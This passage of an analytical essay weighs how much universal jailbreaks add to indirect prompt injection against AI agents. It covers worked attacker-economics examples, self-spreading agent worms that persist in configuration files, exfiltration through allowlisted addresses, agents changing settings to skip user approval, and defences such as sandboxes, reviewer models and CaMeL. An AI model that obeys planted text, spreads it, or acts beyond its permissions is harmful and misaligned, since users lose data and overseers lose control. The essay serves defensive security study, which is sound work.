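A single-task bypass raises cᵢ for one payload. A universal jailbreak raises it for nearly every payload that the model would otherwise refuse.

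Experiments seldom measure the two chances separately, but *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It tested AI agents on nine simulated websites and recorded whether each agent clicked on planted content and whether it then completed the harmful task. Agents clicked on planted pop-ups 52.4% of the time and completed the harmful task 17.1% of the time. If every harmful outcome began with a click, c was about 0.33. The agents that clicked but didn't complete the task may have refused, lost track of it or failed at it.

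That last possibility matters because cᵢ depends on ability as well as willingness, and a jailbreak can increase only willingness. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026), some hijacked agents began sending data to the attacker but failed to collect the secrets they were supposed to send. These partial leaks made up about 49% of results on average for one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

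To illustrate the value of breadth with invented numbers, suppose an attacker is considering 20 payloads, and h is 0.2 for all of them. Eight look like routine development work, and a hijacked agent carries out each one 80% of the time. The other 12 are openly harmful, and the agent carries out each one only 5% of the time.

The attacker spends 20 hours on an injection template. Disguising one harmful payload takes another 10 hours and raises its cᵢ to 0.8. A universal jailbreak takes 60 hours, plus half an hour to fit each harmful payload, and raises cᵢ to 0.7 for all 12. The table shows the expected results if the attacker tries each payload once.

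| Attack | Hours of work | Expected successes (of 20) | Openly harmful successes (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 20 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| Template and one single-task bypass | 30 | 1.55 | 0.27 |
| Template and 12 single-task bypasses | 140 | 3.20 | 1.92 |
| Template and universal jailbreak | 86 | 2.96 | 1.68 |

A universal jailbreak is worth the effort only to an attacker who needs several things that the model would refuse to do. The universal jailbreak achieves nearly as much as 12 separate bypasses for about 60% of the work, and it takes less work than separate bypasses once the attacker wants seven or more of the harmful payloads. An attacker who wants only one payload has no reason to look for it, and one who doesn't care which payload succeeds gets the most successes per hour from the template alone.

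### What the attacker gains

With a single-task bypass, the attacker must choose the payload before planting the text, usually without knowing what the agent can reach. One developer's machine may hold the keys to a customer database, and another may hold nothing of value except permission to publish a popular software package. With a universal jailbreak, nearly every payload would work, so the attacker could choose one after the agent reports what it found.

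Few attackers have shown they can use this freedom. Of the 36 incidents and studies Brodt and colleagues analysed, the hijacked model did reconnaissance in only one, and the attacker could keep sending it new instructions in only two. In most, the attacker fixed the whole plan in advance.

Openly harmful actions matter most when they use the agent's skill. Unlike a fixed program that an agent runs by mistake, a jailbroken agent could use a developer's access to look for unknown flaws in a company's network and write code to exploit them. Such work is much harder to disguise, because a long series of hostile steps has to keep looking like part of the user's project. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks kept GPT-5.6 working through long hacking tasks, although the testers were the agent's users and weren't hijacking someone else's agent.

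A universal jailbreak is also harder to stop by blocking one payload at a time. Suppose a company finds out that attackers are stealing access keys and blocks that action completely. An attacker whose bypass works only for stealing keys needs another 10 hours to develop a replacement. For an attacker with the universal jailbreak, the expected number of openly harmful successes falls only from 1.68 to 1.54, and fitting a new payload takes half an hour.

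### When every agent has the same weakness

Agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use one coding agent, and an attack has a 1% chance of working against each. The expected number of victims is 10 whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the attack will usually hit between 4 and 16 companies. If one shared weakness decides every case, there is a 99% chance that the attack hits none and a 1% chance that it hits all 1,000.

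Real cases fall in between, because companies give their agents different tasks and settings. But an attacker can test the text privately and release it only if it works. The 1% then measures how hard the attack is to find, and should give companies little reassurance once someone has found it.

Any reusable injection could work against many companies whose agents share a model. A universal jailbreak would also work for many different malicious instructions. A company might have tested whether its agent refuses to delete a database, leak keys or plant a backdoor, and concluded that it had three separate protections, when one text could defeat all three. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since a fix by its developer protects every customer at once.

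### Text that spreads itself

A self-spreading injection gets a hijacked agent to pass the text on to other agents. Brodt and colleagues trace the idea to Morris II, a March 2024 demonstration on email assistants, and include a later one, AgentHopper, that spread between coding assistants through code repositories. Whether such text keeps spreading depends on the same quantity that epidemiologists use for a disease:

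R = k × p

Here k is the number of new agents that each infected agent contacts, and p is the chance that a contact becomes infected and able to infect others. The text spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

The largest test is in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands, edits files and exchanges messages with other agents. The attack text had to get an agent to save a copy of the text in its own configuration, carry out a payload after a restart, and pass the text on. All three steps succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for the model Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. If each agent contacts five others, as the researchers assume, each compromised agent would compromise an average of 2.0 to 4.2 others (R).

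On those figures, the text would spread without any jailbreak. But the experiment ran on a private testbed, with no people watching and no other traffic, and Zhang and colleagues expect lower success rates in real channels. They also didn't test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A jailbreak would matter most for agents close to the threshold. Suppose h is 0.3, and a hijacked agent passes the text on half the time, so p is 0.15. With five contacts, R is 0.75, and an outbreak reaches four agents on average before it dies out. If a jailbreak raised the second chance to 0.9, R would be 1.35, and the text could keep spreading. (These numbers are invented.)

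Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as "not a conventional jailbreak or safety bypass", because the agent concludes that it is making a legitimate change to its settings. Refusals still stopped some of the attacks, and a universal jailbreak would target such refusals. The attack's text didn't get into the configuration in 23% of trials, and the researchers report that attempts to change the configuration often triggered refusals. Kimi K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials but carried out the payload in only 48%, because it frequently blocked the resulting commands.

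In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), the attack text passed through three steps between different agent frameworks without being adapted to each, and it used only the agents' normal permissions. Zha and Wang withheld the frameworks' names and most of the detailed figures while the maintainers worked on fixes, so it's hard to judge how reliable the attack is.

### Will a chat jailbreak work from a file?

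Many of the strongest jailbreaks, including Kumar and Maple's attack on GitHub Copilot, rely on several exchanges, but an attacker who plants text in a file can't respond to what the agent does. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena doesn't measure how much this limitation matters, because Dziemian and colleagues gave the agent a single turn.

Self-spreading text is a partial exception, because an infected agent can send follow-up messages to its target. In AgentWorm, the sender could hold a conversation of up to eight turns and restart it twice if it failed. The extra attempts raised the success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

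Injected text also has less authority than a user's message. According to *On Task, Off Track* (2026), when instructions conflict, models should put the system's instructions first, then the user's, then anything in third-party content. Developers train models to respect this order, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the training works. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with injected page content at most 5.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. When the researchers added the attack to the user's instruction, it succeeded 32.5% and 32.9% of the time, respectively.

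The figures for web pages count clicks on the planted content, while those for instructions count completed harm. A click normally comes before the harm, so the true gap is probably wider. Most of the harmful tasks were actions like sending a message or changing a setting, which models have little reason to refuse when the request seems to come from the user. The gap therefore probably has more to do with how much authority models give the source of a request than with whether they refuse harmful tasks.

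An agent's own software can give that authority back to an attacker's text by loading it from a saved file as if the user had written it. Across the three frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 saved files that an attacker's text could reach and that the agent would later load into its prompt. Of these, 26 load in the position of a user's message. Agents followed text in that position much more often than text loaded into the system prompt, although the system prompt is supposed to rank higher. The researchers think models treat the user's turn as a direct command and the system prompt as background.

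Adding a jailbreak to an injection could make the injection less effective. The worked example assumed that h stayed at 0.2, but an agent may be less likely to follow long or strange text, or an input scanner may flag it. If h fell to 0.08, the universal jailbreak would produce 1.18 expected successes, fewer than the 1.40 from the template alone. It would still produce 0.67 openly harmful successes instead of 0.12, so an attacker who needed those might use it anyway.

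But if a model mistakes injected text for its own reasoning, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, one piece of text might raise h and cᵢ together. An attacker who uses a file also avoids the risk of a ban, because it is the victim's account that sets off the safeguards.

A direct test would take universal jailbreaks that work when a user sends them, put them in files the agent reads, and record hijacks and refusals separately. It would also need payloads that the agent should clearly refuse, unlike the Arena's, which fitted the agent's existing work.

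### The case that universality adds little

Attackers don't need to defeat refusals if agents rarely refuse. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates two things that people call privilege escalation. An attacker using an "alignment bypass" defeats the model's refusal training, while one using "capability abuse" gets an agent to use permissions it already has, without having to defeat a refusal. McHugh, who works for the security company Preamble, puts EchoLeak mainly in the second group. In that 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email got the assistant to leak data it could already read.

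Brodt and colleagues concede that injection alone may be enough when the attacker wants something the model would do anyway. Their table of 36 cases supports this. They use the word "jailbreak" for the second stage in only two cases, neither of which involved a coding assistant. For the seven cases that involved coding assistants, they mostly list ways around approvals and other controls. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the labels are loose and researchers demonstrating a flaw usually take the easiest route.

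*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robot arms and recorded no refusals, even when the instruction was openly harmful, so a jailbreak would have had no refusals to bypass. Indirect injections succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time across five combinations of model and reasoning effort.

A single action that looks routine can also let an attacker do many different things without a jailbreak. In the AI Now demonstration, that action was running a program. Maloyan and Namiot describe another example, a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which injected text could get the agent to change its own settings so that later commands ran without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

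Once attackers have stolen a developer's keys, they can do the openly harmful work with a model of their own. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a model to study each machine, devise an attack and install a copy of itself. It ran entirely on a local model, so no company could monitor it or cut it off. An attacker who controls a model like this doesn't need to jailbreak the victim's. The main reason to use the victim's agent instead would be that the best closed models are likely to be better at hacking than one small enough to run on a stolen machine.

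These arguments are strong for theft and sabotage, but some evidence suggests that refusals limit what a hijacked agent will do. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), five of 20 scenarios never succeeded under any of the main test conditions. The paper attributes this to safety training, on the grounds that the five involved destructive or highly privileged actions. That explanation fits the scenario involving mass deletion of emails, but two of the five look harmless, including one that only involved looking up a chief executive's contact details, so something other than refusal must explain at least some of the failures.

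AgentWorm's results are better evidence. When another agent sent the text directly to an agent running GLM-5, the attack succeeded 62% of the time if the payload gathered information about the machine, and 16% if it fetched further commands from the attacker. With 50 trials of each, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. GLM-5 was apparently much more likely to refuse the second payload, though the researchers had worded both to sound like ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of payload made no difference, but they rely on the average success rates for their three payloads, which were fairly close at 69%, 62% and 57% and don't show the difference on GLM-5.

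The two views lead to different predictions:

| Test | If universality adds little | If universality adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Add a working universal jailbreak to existing injections | Success rates barely change | Success rises sharply for payloads that agents now refuse |
| Find out where failed attacks stop | Nearly all stop before the hijack | Many hijacked agents refuse the payload |
| Track real incidents | Attackers keep to theft and running their own programs | More attackers use the victim's agent for long hacking operations |
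| Fix a known universal jailbreak | Injection success stays the same | Injection success falls for many payloads at once |

The second test already favours the sceptics, at least for ordinary payloads, because agents in the INFUSE benchmark hardly ever refused. The question is still open for long hacking operations, because the injection experiments described here didn't use one as a payload.

### Defences that weaken

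Another term in the formula shows which defences would survive a universal jailbreak:

h × cᵢ × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the chance that nothing outside the model stops the action. In the worked example, the jailbreak raised the success rate for an openly harmful payload from 1% to 14%. If an outside control stopped 98% of those actions, the rate would fall to 0.28%. A defence remains useful if it doesn't depend on the judgement of a model that the attacker's text can reach.

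Refusal training fails this test because a jailbreak defeats it. Written safety rules have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues added instructions to OpenClaw's configuration telling the agent not to change its own settings at an outsider's request. The strictest version cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. When that version failed, the agent had usually read both the rule and the attacker's text in the same file and followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

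Asking a second model to approve each action helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions, independently of the agent's mistakes. A jailbroken agent that attempts a harmful payload 70% of the time would then get it through 3.5% of the time. If the same jailbreak also fools the reviewer 80% of the time, the rate rises to 56%. Brodt and colleagues warn of such correlated failures when several agents must agree before one can act, but they don't measure how common these failures are.

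A reviewer is safer if it never sees the attacker's text. The approval check in Claude Code's auto mode works this way, although a hijacked agent could still propose a command that looks harmless.

Filters that look for injected instructions have a poor record against determined attackers. Maloyan and Namiot list six such filters, all with reported failure rates below 12%. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each filter, between 78% and 93% of the attacks got through.

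### Defences that hold

Isolation is the clearest case of a defence that doesn't depend on the model. OpenClaw includes an optional sandbox, a temporary container where the agent does all its tool work and which is deleted when the session ends. With the sandbox on, AgentWorm's success rate was zero with every model, because changes to the configuration never reach the real machine.

Limiting which commands the agent could run stopped every payload but was much less effective against the spread of the text. The text still got into the configuration in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the limits. An infected agent could therefore keep passing the text on until someone relaxed the limits.

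A sandbox can't protect secrets placed inside it, or stop an agent from adding a backdoor to code that the developer later copies out. Brodt and colleagues also rate sandboxes as hard to install and restrictive to use, though easy to maintain.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. An agent without the keys to a company's live systems can't leak them, jailbroken or not. Brodt and colleagues rate least privilege as hard to set up, and someone has to revise the rules whenever the agent gets a new tool. It also doesn't stop every attack. Zha and Wang's attack text needed only the ability to read and write files and send messages, which many agents need for ordinary work. Their proposed defence tracks text from untrusted sources and stops an agent from saving it and later reading it back as part of its instructions. They report that this blocked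 all their attacks.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to steal data. Willison describes three conditions for this kind of theft, and removing any one of them prevents it: the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world. In practice, companies usually allow traffic to a list of approved addresses, and attackers may be able to use one of them. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which the researchers paid $5 for an approved web address that had expired and used it to collect customer data. EchoLeak sent its data through a Microsoft address that the filter allowed. Traffic limits also don't stop an agent from deleting files or damaging code.

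The most ambitious approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the agent's actions. In a system called CaMeL, one model takes the user's request and writes a short program for the whole job. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted material. Even if a jailbreak hidden in a web page took over the second model completely, it could not add a step to the program. It could still make the second model return a false answer, so CaMeL can also enforce rules about where each piece of data may go.

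In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this design on groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Without it, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time. Protecting each agent separately cut the rate to 0.2%. But the researchers also built an attack that worked despite this protection. When one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of a request, the second agent treated the text as an instruction from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels blocked this attack and reduced the success rate on the benchmark to zero.

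The protected agents completed fewer legitimate tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. Coding may fit this design less well than the office work in such benchmarks, because a programmer's next step often depends on an error message or an unfamiliar file. Brodt and colleagues note that fixed plans adapt poorly when the situation keeps changing.

Few users seem to have adopted even the simpler protections. Zhang and colleagues examined OpenClaw configurations posted on GitHub, including 36 backups and 14 active deployments. None of those 50 used the sandbox or restricted commands, although 31 required a login to reach the agent. People who publish their settings may be less careful than most, but inconvenience is probably also a reason. One operator complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version.
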